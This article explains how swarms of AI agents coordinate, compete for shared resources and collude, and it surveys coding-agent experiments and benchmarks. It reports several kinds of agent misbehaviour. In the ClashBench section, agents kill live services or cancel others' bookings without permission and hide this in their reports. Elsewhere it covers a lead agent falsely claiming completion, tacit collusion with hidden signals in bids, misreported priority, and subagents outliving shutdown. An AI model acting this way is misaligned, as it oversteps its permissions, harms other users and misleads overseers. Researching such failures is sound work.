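# Swarms of AI agents: how they coordinate, who gets priority, and when they collude

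## What agent swarms are and what they compete for

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by taking actions, whereas a plain chatbot only answers. Most current agents are large language models run in a loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, divides this loop into planning, acting and observing. The model plans a step, carries it out with its tools (such as a command line, a web browser or a booking system), reads the result and begins again. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex work this way.

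An agent's operator is the person or organisation that it acts for and that can instruct or stop it. The operator is called the "principal" in much of the literature. A swarm is a large number of agents acting at once in a shared environment, where they can observe or message one another. Reid and colleagues count any channel through which one agent affects another as a link, so two agents can be linked without conversing if they both read and write the same file. A swarm's agents can be identical, as when one operator starts a thousand copies of the same agent. Each copy runs separately, with its own record of what it has seen and done.

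Some engineers use "swarm" more narrowly. *From Prompt-Response to Goal-Directed Systems* (2026), a paper on agent software, reserves the word for groups that coordinate without a fixed hierarchy. The wider sense is more useful for questions about priority, because agents can compete for the same machine whether or not one of them is in charge.

In a building with one loading bay, a grocery wholesaler and a furniture shop might each use an agent to arrange deliveries. Both agents try to book the bay for nine o'clock because that slot would help each do the task its operator gave it. This is only slightly beyond what agents do now. Reid and colleagues describe agents from a company called HappyRobot that negotiate rates and book freight by phone and email for DHL, Ryder and others, although the carriers they negotiate with are still largely people.

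### Who gives the orders, and to whom

A subagent is an agent that takes orders from another agent, its parent. The parent, which engineers often call an orchestrator, splits a task, hands out the pieces and assembles the results. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), the orchestrator determines how to combine the subagents' outputs, whether to override their decisions, whether memory carries over from one round to the next, and when to stop. In a fully decentralised system, the agents are peers. Every agent can message every other, and none has authority over the rest. Hybrid systems have an orchestrator but also allow some direct messages between subagents.

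A parent agent can settle a dispute between two subagents, but the whole system then depends on the parent. *From Prompt-Response to Goal-Directed Systems* describes this parent, or orchestrator, as a single point of failure and a possible bottleneck. Reid and colleagues warn that subagents can keep running unseen after someone shuts down the parent, and they recommend that a shutdown signal pass down the whole chain of agents.

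Hierarchy is one matter and ownership another. The wholesaler might run a dispatch agent with one subagent for routes and one for bookings, and the dispatch agent can tell the booking subagent to give up nine o'clock. It cannot tell the furniture shop's agent anything of the kind. Reid and colleagues therefore sort systems by who governs them, or more exactly by the least common governance that binds any two agents in an interaction:

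| Tier | Who governs | At the loading bay |
|---|---|---|
| Singular | One organisation deploys every agent and can change or stop any of them | One firm owns both vans and sets the order |
| Federated | Several organisations accept shared rules, which they agree among themselves or a mediating party sets | Two firms use the landlord's booking system and accept its terms |
| Open | No central authority; at most, voluntary standards | Two firms' vans meet at a kerb that nobody manages |

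With each step down the table, the individual operator has less control. A single owner can rewrite both agents' instructions, while two firms under a landlord's terms can each rewrite only their own and must leave the rest to the landlord. A company can also easily misjudge how much it controls. It may believe that it governs its whole system because its agents deal only with human customers, but that stops being true as soon as one customer sends an agent instead. Reid and colleagues extend "organisation" to include a division or even a team, which seems right because two teams in one company, each with its own deadline, can have much the same trouble as two firms.

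### What runs short

A shared resource is anything that several agents need and cannot all use at once. The longest list, with 55 types, is in *ClashBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026), a test of what agents do when something they need is already in use. Most are computing resources, such as file locks, network ports, memory, disk space, software licences and graphics processor memory. The rest are everyday resources such as meeting rooms, reservations and household assets.

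Agents also compete for access to language models, since every step an agent takes requires a call to one. *Towards Fair Resource Sharing in Agentic LLM Serving* (2026) describes three tiers of service: hardware dedicated to one customer, a priority tier with faster responses, and a standard tier whose speed varies with the load. Customers can therefore already buy priority for their agents. Reid and colleagues add other contested resources, including prepaid credit for online services, water in a reservoir, and the capacity of a power line. Agents can also compete for airspace and customers.

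Contention is the state in which demand for a shared resource exceeds what it can serve at that moment. Xie and colleagues write the condition as

C_A + C_B > C_R

where C_R is the capacity of the resource, C_A the part that an existing task occupies and C_B the part that a new task requires. For the loading bay, counting in vans, that is 1 + 1 > 1. Some resources have no meaningful quantity (a lock is either free or taken), and there the condition is simply that the two claims cannot coexist. Sharing alone does not count. The new task must succeed when the resource is free, fail or fall short while the existing task holds it, and recover once the existing task lets go. A van at nine and a van at ten share the bay without contention.

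Agents can make contention worse where people usually would not. *ToolSched* (2026), a paper on agents that run on the same machine, points out that people who share a server notice when it is crowded and talk to each other. By default, an agent inside a container (a software enclosure that separates one program from the next) has no information about the agents in other containers. When a command fails for lack of memory, the agent may retry it repeatedly, which adds to the load that caused the failure. A failure can also waste a lot of work. According to *HiveMind* (2026), a single coding session may use 50,000 to 500,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) over dozens of calls, each of which depends on the one before, and an agent typically cannot recover when a call fails midway.

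### How to settle who goes first

Priority is the right to use a shared resource before others. Arbitration is any procedure that settles who has priority, such as a rule, a price, a vote or a decision-maker. Even honest and competent agents need arbitration, because it can be impossible to grant every valid request. *Auditing Action Settlement in LLM Agent Environments* (2026) studies this problem with agents that ask to move into the same cell. If the software grants requests in the order in which replies arrive, that order changes who gets in, even though the agents' intentions are the same. If the software refuses every conflicting request, the order no longer matters, but useful activity may stop. At the loading bay, granting requests in order of arrival favours the firm with the faster connection, while refusing conflicting requests leaves the bay empty at nine.

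The most familiar remedy is a central scheduler. *HiveMind* borrows the idea from operating systems, which use one to divide a processor among many programs. Admission control caps how many agents run at once, and a priority queue serves short or valuable jobs first. This works well where one party has authority over every agent, either because it operates them all or because everyone has accepted its control.

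With a fixed rule, such as "first come, first served" or "perishable goods go first", whoever is in charge doesn't have to judge each case as it arises, but the rule can't take account of unusual circumstances. If the rule depends on declared need, an agent competing for a shared resource can also misreport its priority, as Reid and colleagues mention. For example, a furniture agent could falsely claim that its sofas are perishable so that they go first.

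Charging agents for what they request discourages them from exaggerating their needs. In *Conflict-Aware Autonomous Resource Orchestration for 5G Edge Slicing* (2026), several virtual networks on the same hardware compete for processor time and bandwidth in a sealed-bid auction. A language model reads the operator's plain-language instruction, such as a notice of a public-safety emergency, and turns it into a priority weight between 1 and 10. At equal congestion, a network with a higher weight requests a larger increase in capacity. Deterministic software then runs the recurring auctions without calling the model again. The operator still decides whose need counts, and the auction only carries out that decision. Rival firms have no shared operator to set priorities, so capacity may go to the richer firm even when another needs it more urgently.

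Agents can also negotiate. *SCARCE* (2026) gives each agent in a group its own coding task and hard deadline, but the group has only one place to run code. Each agent states the queue position it wants, the time it needs and a bid, paid from credits it received at the start. The bids are public, but the agents are told to keep their remaining credits and time private, so none can be sure how urgently the others need to run their code. The experiment combines negotiation with pricing, as often happens elsewhere. The grocery agent, for example, might offer money for nine o'clock today, or offer to give way tomorrow in return.

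Agents can also take resources by force. Xie and colleagues gave agents a task that needed a resource already in use. The agents had the system privileges to stop whatever was using it, but not permission to do so. Across 17 models, the agent finished its own task and left the existing one broken in 44.5% of runs. An agent running GPT-5.5 killed a live service to free a graphics processor. Another, running Qwen3.8-Max, had to book a room for eight, but another team's recurring meeting had taken the only suitable one. The agent cancelled that meeting and reported only that the booking had gone through. In 31.9% of the successful takeovers, the final message mentioned neither the conflict nor what the agent had done about it. Telling agents to leave existing tasks alone reduced the takeovers but did not end them.

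Xie and colleagues built every case to contain a conflict and let the agents act without asking for approval, so these percentages don't measure how often agents seize resources in daily use. They suggest what to expect where agents have broad privileges and no system for settling conflicts. In the loading bay example, the equivalent would be an agent that uses its access to the landlord's calendar to delete the other firm's reservation.

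### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a Cooperative AI Foundation report, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) classify failures among agents by whether cooperation is desirable and how far the agents' objectives coincide. A failure to cooperate is miscoordination when the agents have the same objective, and conflict when their objectives differ but overlap. Collusion is cooperation that nobody outside the group wants.

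Miscoordination requires agents to have identical or nearly identical preferences over outcomes, so two agents that each want the same prize do not qualify. The two vans, as described so far, are therefore not an example. They could become one if neither firm minded whether it unloaded at nine or half past, as long as the vans did not meet. The agents might still follow different conventions about who goes first. If the grocery agent gives priority to perishable goods and the furniture agent gives priority to the earlier booking, which is its own, both vans pull in at nine and neither can unload.

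Hammond and colleagues deliberately produced a miscoordination failure. They trained one model on American driving rules, under which drivers move right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, which they describe as requiring drivers to move left. Together, the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Agents that share a goal can usually avoid such failures by telling each other their plans, because they have no reason to lie or to ignore what they are told. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become rarer as models improve, but they do not expect the same of conflict or collusion.

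Conflict also has a technical meaning, which covers any outcome among agents with partly opposed interests where another possible outcome would have made at least one party better off and none worse off. (Economists say that such an outcome lies off the Pareto frontier.) Suppose again that both firms really do want nine o'clock. If the groceries get it and the furniture waits until half past, the shop is disappointed, but this is not conflict, since the shop could only gain at the wholesaler's expense. It is conflict if both agents send their vans at seven to hold the place and two drivers sit idle for two hours, because the vans could have unloaded in the same order without the wait. It is also conflict if each agent books every slot from eight until noon and cancels most of them later, which more capable agents could do faster. Hammond and colleagues give a similar example of an assistant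 that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose in the evening.

Collusion has no agreed definition. Hammond and colleagues describe it as cooperation that is usually secretive, comes at the expense of others, and tends to break a law, rule or ethical standard. Reid and colleagues emphasize the rules, describing collusion as agents finding a strategy that serves their own goals but that the shared agreement prohibits. A workable definition that covers both is cooperation among agents that harms a third party or breaks the rules of the setting.

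The same arrangement can be welcome or harmful, depending on who bears the cost and what the rules permit. Suppose the two agents take turns using the bay at nine, with groceries on Mondays and Wednesdays and furniture on Tuesdays and Thursdays. If the landlord provides the bay free of charge, the rota saves everybody time and harms nobody. Suppose instead that the landlord auctions the nine o'clock slot each morning and requires independent bids. The vans keep the same schedule, but one agent now stays out of each auction, the other wins at the minimum price, and the landlord loses the extra money that competing bids would have brought in. If the landlord then drops the auction, charges a flat fee and invites the carriers to work out a rota, taking turns is unobjectionable again.

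Harm to a third party is the harder half of the definition to apply. A permitted rota might permanently shut a third courier out of the nine o'clock slot, but most successful partnerships leave some rival worse off. Whether the courier has a complaint depends on what the setting was supposed to protect, which may be unsettled. Hammond and colleagues note that some collusion among AI systems may currently be lawful because existing legislation may not cover it. Operators also have less reason to look for collusion than for conflict, which wastes their money. Reid and colleagues observe that collusion usually makes operators money, at the expense of consumers and the market.

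Collusion is explicit when the agents arrange it through messages or an agreement, even one as brief as "You take Tuesdays." It is tacit when each agent only watches what the other does and reacts. For example, the furniture agent might bid against the grocery agent for Monday's slot, and the grocery agent might retaliate by bidding up the price of the furniture agent's slot on Tuesday. After some weeks, neither bids on the other's days. A landlord who reads all their messages finds no sign of collusion, because they never discussed it. This pattern needs repeated auctions, since an agent that will never meet the other again has no retaliation to fear. Reid and colleagues add a variant in which agents hide signals in innocent-looking text, or in the size and timing of their bids.

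Bids can also be low when agents are not reacting to each other. Two agents that run on the same model with similar instructions may both bid the minimum from the first morning because the same reasoning led them to the same number. This is correlated behaviour, in which agents that share a model, a prompt or a situation make similar choices without sending each other messages. Hammond and colleagues raise the possibility when they warn that the distinction between explicit and tacit collusion may not hold for AI systems, whose choices can align through a common cause. The landlord loses the same money either way, but the remedy differs. A small experiment would help to tell the cases apart. If someone raises one agent's bid for a few mornings and the other agent's bids do not change, the two were probably never reacting to each other.

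## Coding agents sharing one repository

A repository holds a software project's files and the history of every change to them. Programmers usually manage it with Git. Each programmer works on a copy of the project, saves a set of changes as a commit, and merges it into the shared main version. Changes to different files usually merge without trouble. If two people have changed the same lines, Git reports a merge conflict, and someone has to decide what the combined version should be. On many projects, a programmer opens a pull request before merging, which is a proposal to merge that others can review.

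Coding agents often work in the same repository at the same time. *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (2026) cites a count of 33,596 pull requests by agents, of which 79.4% were open at the same time as another agent's. These overlaps occurred in 40.2% of the repositories. Most overlaps need not cause trouble. In the paper's replay of 716 pairs of overlapping pull requests, 23% had conflicting text, although the sample was not representative.

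### Claiming tasks under a lock

In January 2026 Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, reported that hundreds of agents had spent close to a week building a web browser in one repository. Several earlier designs for coordinating agents had failed. Wilson Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes the attempts in order, and Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* later gave a longer account.

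The first agents all had equal status. Each one read a shared file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated the file. Only one agent at a time could hold the file's lock, and agents were supposed to hold it before changing the file.

Suppose the file lists two free tasks, a parser for style sheets and a font loader, and agents A and B both need work. Without a lock, both can read the file while the parser is still free and write their names beside it. The later write erases the earlier one, and both agents build the same parser. If each agent must lock the file before reading it, A can claim the parser and release the lock while B waits. B then reads the updated file and takes the font loader.

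In practice, agents held the lock for too long or failed to release it. Twenty agents got through about as much work as two or three, because they spent most of their time waiting. (The figure in Lin's longer account is one to three.) For example, if a task takes an hour and the agent holds the lock for twenty minutes of it, three agents are enough to keep the lock in constant use, and adding seventeen more doesn't get more work done.

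Agents also failed while holding the lock. If A crashes at that point, B and the other agents have to wait until a person or a supervising program intervenes. A lock with an expiry time, called a lease, limits the wait. A might receive the lock for two minutes and have to renew it if it needs longer. If A crashes, it stops renewing, and B can take over when the two minutes are up. A shorter lease reduces the wait after a crash but is more likely to expire while a slow agent is still working. If A was only slow and writes to the file after its lease expires, it may undo B's work, so the software also has to refuse writes from any agent whose lease has expired.

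Leases would have solved only part of Cursor's problem. Some agents tried to take a lock they already held, and others changed the file without taking the lock. *Before the Pull Request* (Sarkar, 2026) reports a further limit, found by testing leases in Sarkar's own coordination tool with 32 simulated agents. With no coordination, 78% of completed work repeated a task that was already done. Leases alone reduced this only to 64%, because a lease stops two agents from doing a task at the same time but doesn't stop one from redoing it later. Adding a shared record of finished tasks reduced it to zero. However, the simulated agents were scripts working through abstract tasks, and they always respected a lease, whereas some of Cursor's agents ignored the lock.

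### Checking for changes at the moment of writing

Lin next replaced the locks with optimistic concurrency control. Any agent can read the file at any time, but a write fails if the file has changed since the agent read it. Suppose A and B both read version 7. A claims the parser, which creates version 8. B then tries to claim the parser too, but its write fails because it was based on version 7. B reads version 8, finds A's name beside the parser and claims the font loader instead. Neither agent waits for the other, and an agent that crashes leaves no lock behind.

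An agent whose write fails has to repeat work, and how much depends on what it was writing. Redoing a write to a task list takes a few seconds, but a failed change to the code may force the agent to redo everything it has just written. In scripted tests, *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) had *n* agents rewrite the same file at once and counted *n* − 1 conflicts, as expected if the first change goes in and every later one collides with it. A detector that warned agents about collisions did no better than no coordination, because the warning arrived after the edit. A planner that scheduled the work to avoid collisions kept conflicts at zero with 2 to 32 agents.

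Cursor's optimistic version was simpler and sturdier than the locks, but no agent took responsibility for hard problems. The agents made small, safe changes instead, and work continued for long periods without progress. Lin blames the lack of structure. That seems right, since a lock or a version check can decide which agent gets a task when two want it, but doesn't give any agent a reason to take a task that none of them wants.

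### Planners, workers and a judge

The next design gave agents separate roles. Planners explored the code and created tasks, and could start sub-planners for specific areas. Workers each took one task, finished it and pushed the result to the shared repository. At the end of each cycle, a judge agent decided whether to continue. If so, the next cycle started fresh.

With two workers, A and B, the planner might issue one task for the parser and one for the font loader. A takes the first and B the second, without negotiating. If A finds that the parser needs a change elsewhere, it can report this when it hands in its work, and the planner can create a new task. Hard jobs no longer depend on a volunteer, because the planner keeps issuing whatever tasks the goal still requires.

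Lin tried several designs before settling on one. In the first of these, a planner wrote the whole plan in advance and a lead agent carried it out, but the slowest worker held everyone up. Lin then had the lead agent do the planning too. It stopped launching workers, wrote code itself and claimed prematurely that it had finished, apparently because it had too many jobs at once. In the final design, planners never write code, workers never plan, and workers don't communicate with one another. Lin dropped the judge after finding that the agents followed instructions to completion reasonably well without it. He also dropped an "integrator" that checked and merged every change, because hundreds of workers had to queue to hand in their work, much as agents had queued to claim work under the lock.

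Requiring every commit to be free of errors was another bottleneck. A single typo could stall the whole system because many agents would leave their own tasks to fix it and get in each other's way. Lin accepted a small, steady error rate instead, and the swarm reached about 1,000 commits an hour.

The agents wrote over a million lines of code for the browser, and Lin told Willison, an independent developer, that about 2,000 of them were running at the peak. According to Goldman (2026), in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI to build…*, Cursor's chief executive wrote that the browser "kind of works". Willison (2026), in a post also titled *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, compiled it and found the pages legible, with obvious glitches. At first the project had failing automated checks and no build instructions. These results don't show how much the hierarchy helped,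 because Cursor revised its prompts along with the structure, and Lin thinks the prompts mattered more than either the models or the software around them.

In a later Cursor test, described in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Lin had the old swarm and a redesigned one rebuild SQLite, a widely used database, from its 835-page manual. Both swarms had planners and workers, the same models and the same amount of time. With the model Grok 4.5, the old swarm had over 70,000 merge conflicts in about two hours before Lin paused it, while the new one had fewer than 1,000 in four hours. Lin had written in January that workers could handle conflicts themselves, but he now writes that they are bad at it and tend to either overwrite the other agent's change or abandon their own.

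In the new swarm, a neutral agent resolves each conflict. Planners must ensure that no two branches of the hierarchy decide the same design question, because the old swarm had built three separate SQL packages. Workers can also flag a file that has grown too large, and another agent then splits it up. The most contested file in the old run had 7,771 conflicts from 1,173 agents, while its counterpart in the new run had 47 conflicts. After four hours, the new swarms passed between 73% and 85% of a hidden test suite, depending on the models, while the old ones passed between 11% and 77%. Cursor ran the comparison on its own product and changed many things together, so it is hard to say which change contributed most to the improvement. But the old swarm's problems show that having planners and workers does not alone stop agents from seriously interfering with each other's work.

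### Merging without sharing

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) reports a similar test of the company's Claude models. Swarms of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game playable in a web browser. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and each swarm had a forum and a repository.

Anthropic measured the fraction of pull requests that the agents merged and how much they shared files. To calculate an agent's code sharing, let *w* be the fraction of a file that the agent wrote. Other agents then wrote 1 − *w*. The score averages 1 − *w* over all the agent's files, giving more weight to the files it wrote more of:

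code sharing = Σ *w*(1 − *w*) / Σ *w*

An agent that wrote 90 lines of one 100-line file and 10 lines of another scores (0.09 + 0.09) / 1, or 0.18. A score of zero means the agent worked only on files nobody else touched, and a score near one means it mostly made small additions to other agents' files.

The older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, merged a smaller fraction of their pull requests as the swarm grew. With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 opened 980, and both left most of them unmerged. The pull requests often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, but their agents hardly shared files. The typical agent wrote nearly everything in the files it worked on, which avoids conflicts. Only Sonnet 5, the newest model in the test, shared files fairly heavily and still merged most of its work.

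None of the swarms made a good game. The games did not run at human speed, and their interfaces were baffling. The merge figures therefore measure whether the agents could get their work into one repository, but not whether they could build something together.

### Why a "CEO" made little difference

Anthropic also tried three sets of instructions. The basic prompt asked agents to form teams and work together. Another prescribed the teams, such as core programming, artistic direction and play-testing. A third made one agent the CEO and told the rest to take assignments from it. The choice made little difference, which seems to conflict with Cursor's finding that separate roles solved most of its coordination problems.

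The two companies probably tested different things. Cursor built its hierarchy into the software, so workers received tasks only from planners and couldn't message each other. Anthropic's CEO agent got its authority only from a prompt. All the agents still shared the same forum and repository, so the instruction to obey the CEO didn't limit what they could see or do. The CEO also had to direct up to 79 agents. Cursor's closest equivalent was a lead agent that did all the planning and supervision itself. It failed too, and Lin fixed the problem by dividing the planning among several agents.

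The type of task may also matter. A browser can be checked against published standards, but a game has to be fun, and a CEO agent with poor taste can't do much to improve a dull one. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand, 2026) tested managerial authority on work that is similarly hard to judge. Teams of five agents wrote business reports on 43 laptops, with a manager that could either order revisions or only comment. When the manager could order revisions, the reports were less clear and less useful, and the teams used 51.5% more tokens. Those teams' first drafts were no worse than the others', so the revisions seem to have made the reports worse.

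Agachan and colleagues conclude that authority improves quality when the manager can verify the work and harms it otherwise. Their experiment supports only the claim about harm. A manager could check the laptops' specifications in the reports, but these scored close to perfect in both arrangements, so there was little for authority to improve.

Cursor may also have given its hierarchy too much credit. The old SQLite swarm had a hierarchy and still produced 70,000 conflicts. Cursor then added mostly procedures, such as a neutral party for merges and a rule about who decides each design question. Anthropic's prompts prescribed teams or a boss, but a boss is of limited use without a way to settle conflicts. A fair test would run the same models on the same project under both companies' arrangements, but neither company reports one.

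### A search that agents can divide

Coordination is easier when one agent's mistake does not spoil another's work. In another test, Anthropic gave 45 agents the same prompt to find security vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects. The agents shared a forum, where they could agree on how to work, and reviewed each other's findings. An arbiter agent decided whether each finding was valid and new. For comparison, Anthropic assigned independent agents to particular sections of the code.

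With Mythos Preview, the swarm found 266 vulnerabilities using 27 million tokens, or about 9.9 per million, and the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million, or about 3.2 per million. Part of this threefold difference arises because the independent agents had instructions to search only the core directories of each project, while roughly half of the swarm's finds were elsewhere. Counting only the core directories, the swarm found about 4.9 per million tokens, and Anthropic describes the two methods as comparable.

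The matched figures still favour the swarm by about half, but a difference of that size is weak evidence when one side has only 21 finds. The match is also imperfect. It excludes the swarm's finds outside the core directories, but the swarm's 27 million tokens include any it spent there. On the other hand, the swarm could choose where to look within the core code and may have picked the easiest places. The test does suggest that much of the swarm's raw advantage came from the freedom to choose where to search, which independent agents could also have.

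The two methods found only 12 of the same vulnerabilities. The swarm found far more overall but missed 9 of the 21 that the independent agents found, so there is a case for running both. The swarm's agents built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. Anthropic expects such specialisation to eventually outperform uncoordinated search, but the matched comparison doesn't yet show this.

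### What controlled comparisons add

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, a study by researchers at Google and MIT, compared single agents with small teams in 260 configurations, using models from 2025. How easily a task could be divided also explained much of the variation in results. Centralised teams did 80.8% better than a single agent at financial analysis, where agents could examine company filings, news and operations separately. Teams of independent agents did 70% worse than a single agent at planning in Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before.

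Teams of agents scored lower than single agents on software engineering. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports and requests from GitHub, single agents solved 52.2% of the tasks on average. In relative terms, teams that communicated did between 2.1% and 5.4% worse, and teams that did not communicate did 14.9% worse. Each configuration attempted only 20 of these tasks, so the smaller differences may well be noise. The study also gave each team the same total amount of computing as a single agent, whereas Lin was asking whether ten times the computing could produce ten times the useful work. A swarm can use a fixed amount of computing poorly and still finish a large project sooner.

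Coordination problems are more pronounced when two agents must change related code. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave two agents one feature each to add to separate copies of the same project, then merged the results. Agents running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about 25% of the tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent adding both features. On a smaller and evidently easier set of 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

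Some of that fall would occur even without coordination problems if each new agent added another feature that might fail. Two agents that each succeed 83% of the time will both succeed in about 69% of cases. Four such agents will all succeed in about 47%, still well above the 30% that Khatua and colleagues observed.

Messages between the agents reduced merge conflicts but did not raise the success rate. The agents used them to agree on who would edit which lines, but often didn't discuss what the code should do. In one case, two agents successfully divided up the lines but never discussed the values their functions should use. In 42% of the failures the researchers reviewed by hand, one agent had clearly explained its work, but the other carried on as if that work weren't happening.

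Newer models still have this problem. In *Relic* (2026), a single agent running Claude Opus 4.6 completed 26 of 47 CooperBench tasks, while two peers completed 13. The paper's own system, which also uses two peers and no permanent leader, completed 28. The designers tested their own system, and its lead over one agent is tiny, but the result suggests that equals can work together if the software around them is good enough. *CoCoBench* (2026), which tests planning in simulated physical tasks, also offers some encouragement. Average success fell from 48.8% with two agents to 43.1% with four, but the strongest models lost comparatively little.

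All these agents were working towards a common project for one operator. Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, instead tested agents serving two developers who each want a different change to the same code. The hardest pairs of requests collide if each agent simply carries out its own, but a careful programmer could satisfy both. (That was not an option in a separate Anthropic experiment, in which three agents had orders to rewrite one server in three different languages.) With Claude Opus 4.8, the results for these pairs were:

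| Arrangement | Both requests satisfied | Token cost, relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|
| One agent receives both requests | 62% | 1.00 |
| An orchestrator gives one request to each subagent | 58% | 1.58 |
| Two agents see both requests and can exchange messages | 56% | 2.74 |
| Two agents take turns | 54% | 1.18 |
| Two agents work at once, each aware of the other | 26% | 1.14 |
| Two agents work at once and can exchange messages | 20% | 1.42 |
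| Two agents work at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 1.17 |

A message channel helped little unless the agents also received each other's requests. They generally knew what to discuss, but they read messages too late or agreed on a design and then didn't follow it. The orchestrator did much better, but someone must have the authority to appoint it. Two developers at one company can probably arrange that, but developers at rival firms may not want to show their plans to a shared orchestrator.

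Taking turns needs no such disclosure. It amounts to locking the entire repository, and it recovered most of the lost performance while using almost the same number of tokens as working simultaneously. But it is slow, since the last of a hundred agents would have to wait for the other 99. It also doesn't protect earlier work. When Mediratta and colleagues showed agents the history of earlier edits, thinking it might help them respect one another's changes, the share of hand-offs in which the second agent overwrote the first one's work rose from 15% to 30%. The agents often mistook the other developer's code for a failed attempt at their own task and replaced it.

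## A flooded job queue and a server fought over by three agents

Git flags conflicts between agents that share a repository, but in two other tests from its August 2026 report, Anthropic gave Claude agents a shared resource and nothing that settled who went first. In one, the agents competed for places in a job queue. In the other, three agents on one server had conflicting orders.

### How the queue flooded

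A job queue is a waiting list for a machine's time. Anthropic asked agents to manage job queues for a system with finite bandwidth and gave them no other means to coordinate. The agents soon wrote background programs that each asked the system 30 times a second to take their jobs. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs, about one for every 20,500 requests. Most of the requests were wasted, but Anthropic doesn't report how many jobs the system could have accepted without the flood, so it's unclear how much capacity, if any, went unused.

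Each agent had a reason to poll quickly. Suppose ten agents each send one request a second, and the system picks a request at random whenever it has room. Each agent gets a tenth of the places. If one starts polling 30 times a second, it sends 30 of every 39 requests and gets 77% of the places. Once the other nine do the same, each agent is back to a tenth, and the system has to handle 300 requests a second instead of ten. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this "competitive resource overreach", in which requests that are reasonable one at a time add up to more than the resource can serve.

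Agents with nothing in common could also flood the queue, because they would all have the same incentive. But some would probably take longer than others to do it, and some might never think of it. Anthropic blames the flood on correlated behaviour among copies of one model, and found such behaviour in other tests too. In an early version of the game-building test, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of the repository the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When each agent in a swarm was told to create something impressive, more than half chose either a ray tracer (a program that draws images by simulating light) or a compiler that can compile itself.

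The agents in that swarm could talk to each other, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures. Communication didn't help in a repeated prisoner's dilemma either, where each player does better by defecting, whatever the others do, but all do better if everyone cooperates than if everyone defects. The agents settled on the same strategy and all defected at the same time, which lowered their total score.

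These examples are striking, but they don't show how often the problem occurs, and Anthropic expects agents to vary more outside the laboratory, where they will have different histories and won't all run on Claude. Still, the problem also occurred in practical work when agents on an engineering project at Anthropic tried to compile the Linux kernel. Each one hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes. Randomness helped with testing on the same project. Each agent ran quick checks on its own random sample of the tests, which stayed the same from one check to the next, so it could tell whether it had broken something while the group as a whole still covered all the files.

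### Thirty agents and one slot

Some simple arithmetic shows why both the rate and the likeness matter. Suppose time comes in slots, and a slot is useful only if exactly one agent tries to use it, as when two radios on one channel drown each other out. There are *n* agents, and each tries with probability *p*, independently of the rest. The probability that one particular agent tries while the other *n* − 1 hold back is *p*(1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1). Any of the *n* agents could be the lone one, so

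P(slot used) = *np*(1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1)

For 30 agents, this gives:

| Probability that each agent tries | Average attempts per slot | Probability that the slot is used |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.22 |
| 1/30 | 1 | 0.37 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 15 | 0.00000003 |

The best choice is *p* = 1/*n*, which averages one attempt per slot. Even then, about 36% of slots stay empty and 26% have a collision. At *p* = 0.5, the agents would successfully use only about one slot in 36 million. A job queue may waste fewer slots than a radio channel, because a server can often accept one of several simultaneous requests. The main problem with a flood is then the work of receiving and rejecting the rest.

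The formula also assumes that the agents decide independently. Suppose instead that all 30 read the same clock, reason the same way and try together in one slot out of 30. Each agent tries as often as in the best case above, but never alone, so the probability of a useful slot falls from 0.37 to zero.

In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) produced nearly this situation. Two copies of a model had to collect eight balls within ten steps without communicating, and if both picked the same ball, neither got it. With the model's temperature (which controls how random its output is) at zero, the pair never finished. Both picked the most obvious ball, collided, revised their choice in the same way and collided again. Naming one agent "Leader" and the other "Follower" didn't help, because the names don't specify which ball each agent should take.

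A higher temperature separates the agents some of the time. But if *N* agents choose independently among *K* targets with the same probabilities, the chance that they all choose different ones is at most

(1 − 1/*K*)(1 − 2/*K*) … (1 − (*N* − 1)/*K*)

For two agents and eight balls, this is 7/8. For five agents and five balls, it is less than 4%.

Yuan and colleagues propose a prompt that has each agent work out from the scene whether the group should divide the targets or tackle them together, then do the part its role assigns. For example, the leader might start from the left and the follower from the right. Agents with this prompt succeeded in 99.6% of episodes, compared with 71.1% for agents that tried to predict each other's choices. The researchers designed both the prompt and the test, but the reasoning behind the prompt is sound. Once two copies have different roles, their similarity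 helps, because they are likely to divide the work the same way.

In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) tested a repeated version of the problem. In each round, three or four agents, again unable to communicate, decided whether to request a resource that could serve one or two of them. An agent gained a point if it requested the resource and there was room for everyone who did, or if it stayed out and the others overloaded the system. Otherwise it lost a point. Three agents competing for a single place would overload the system in 25.9% of rounds if each made a request at random with a one-in-three chance. In the experiments, smaller models overloaded it 53.8% of the time and larger models 72.5%.

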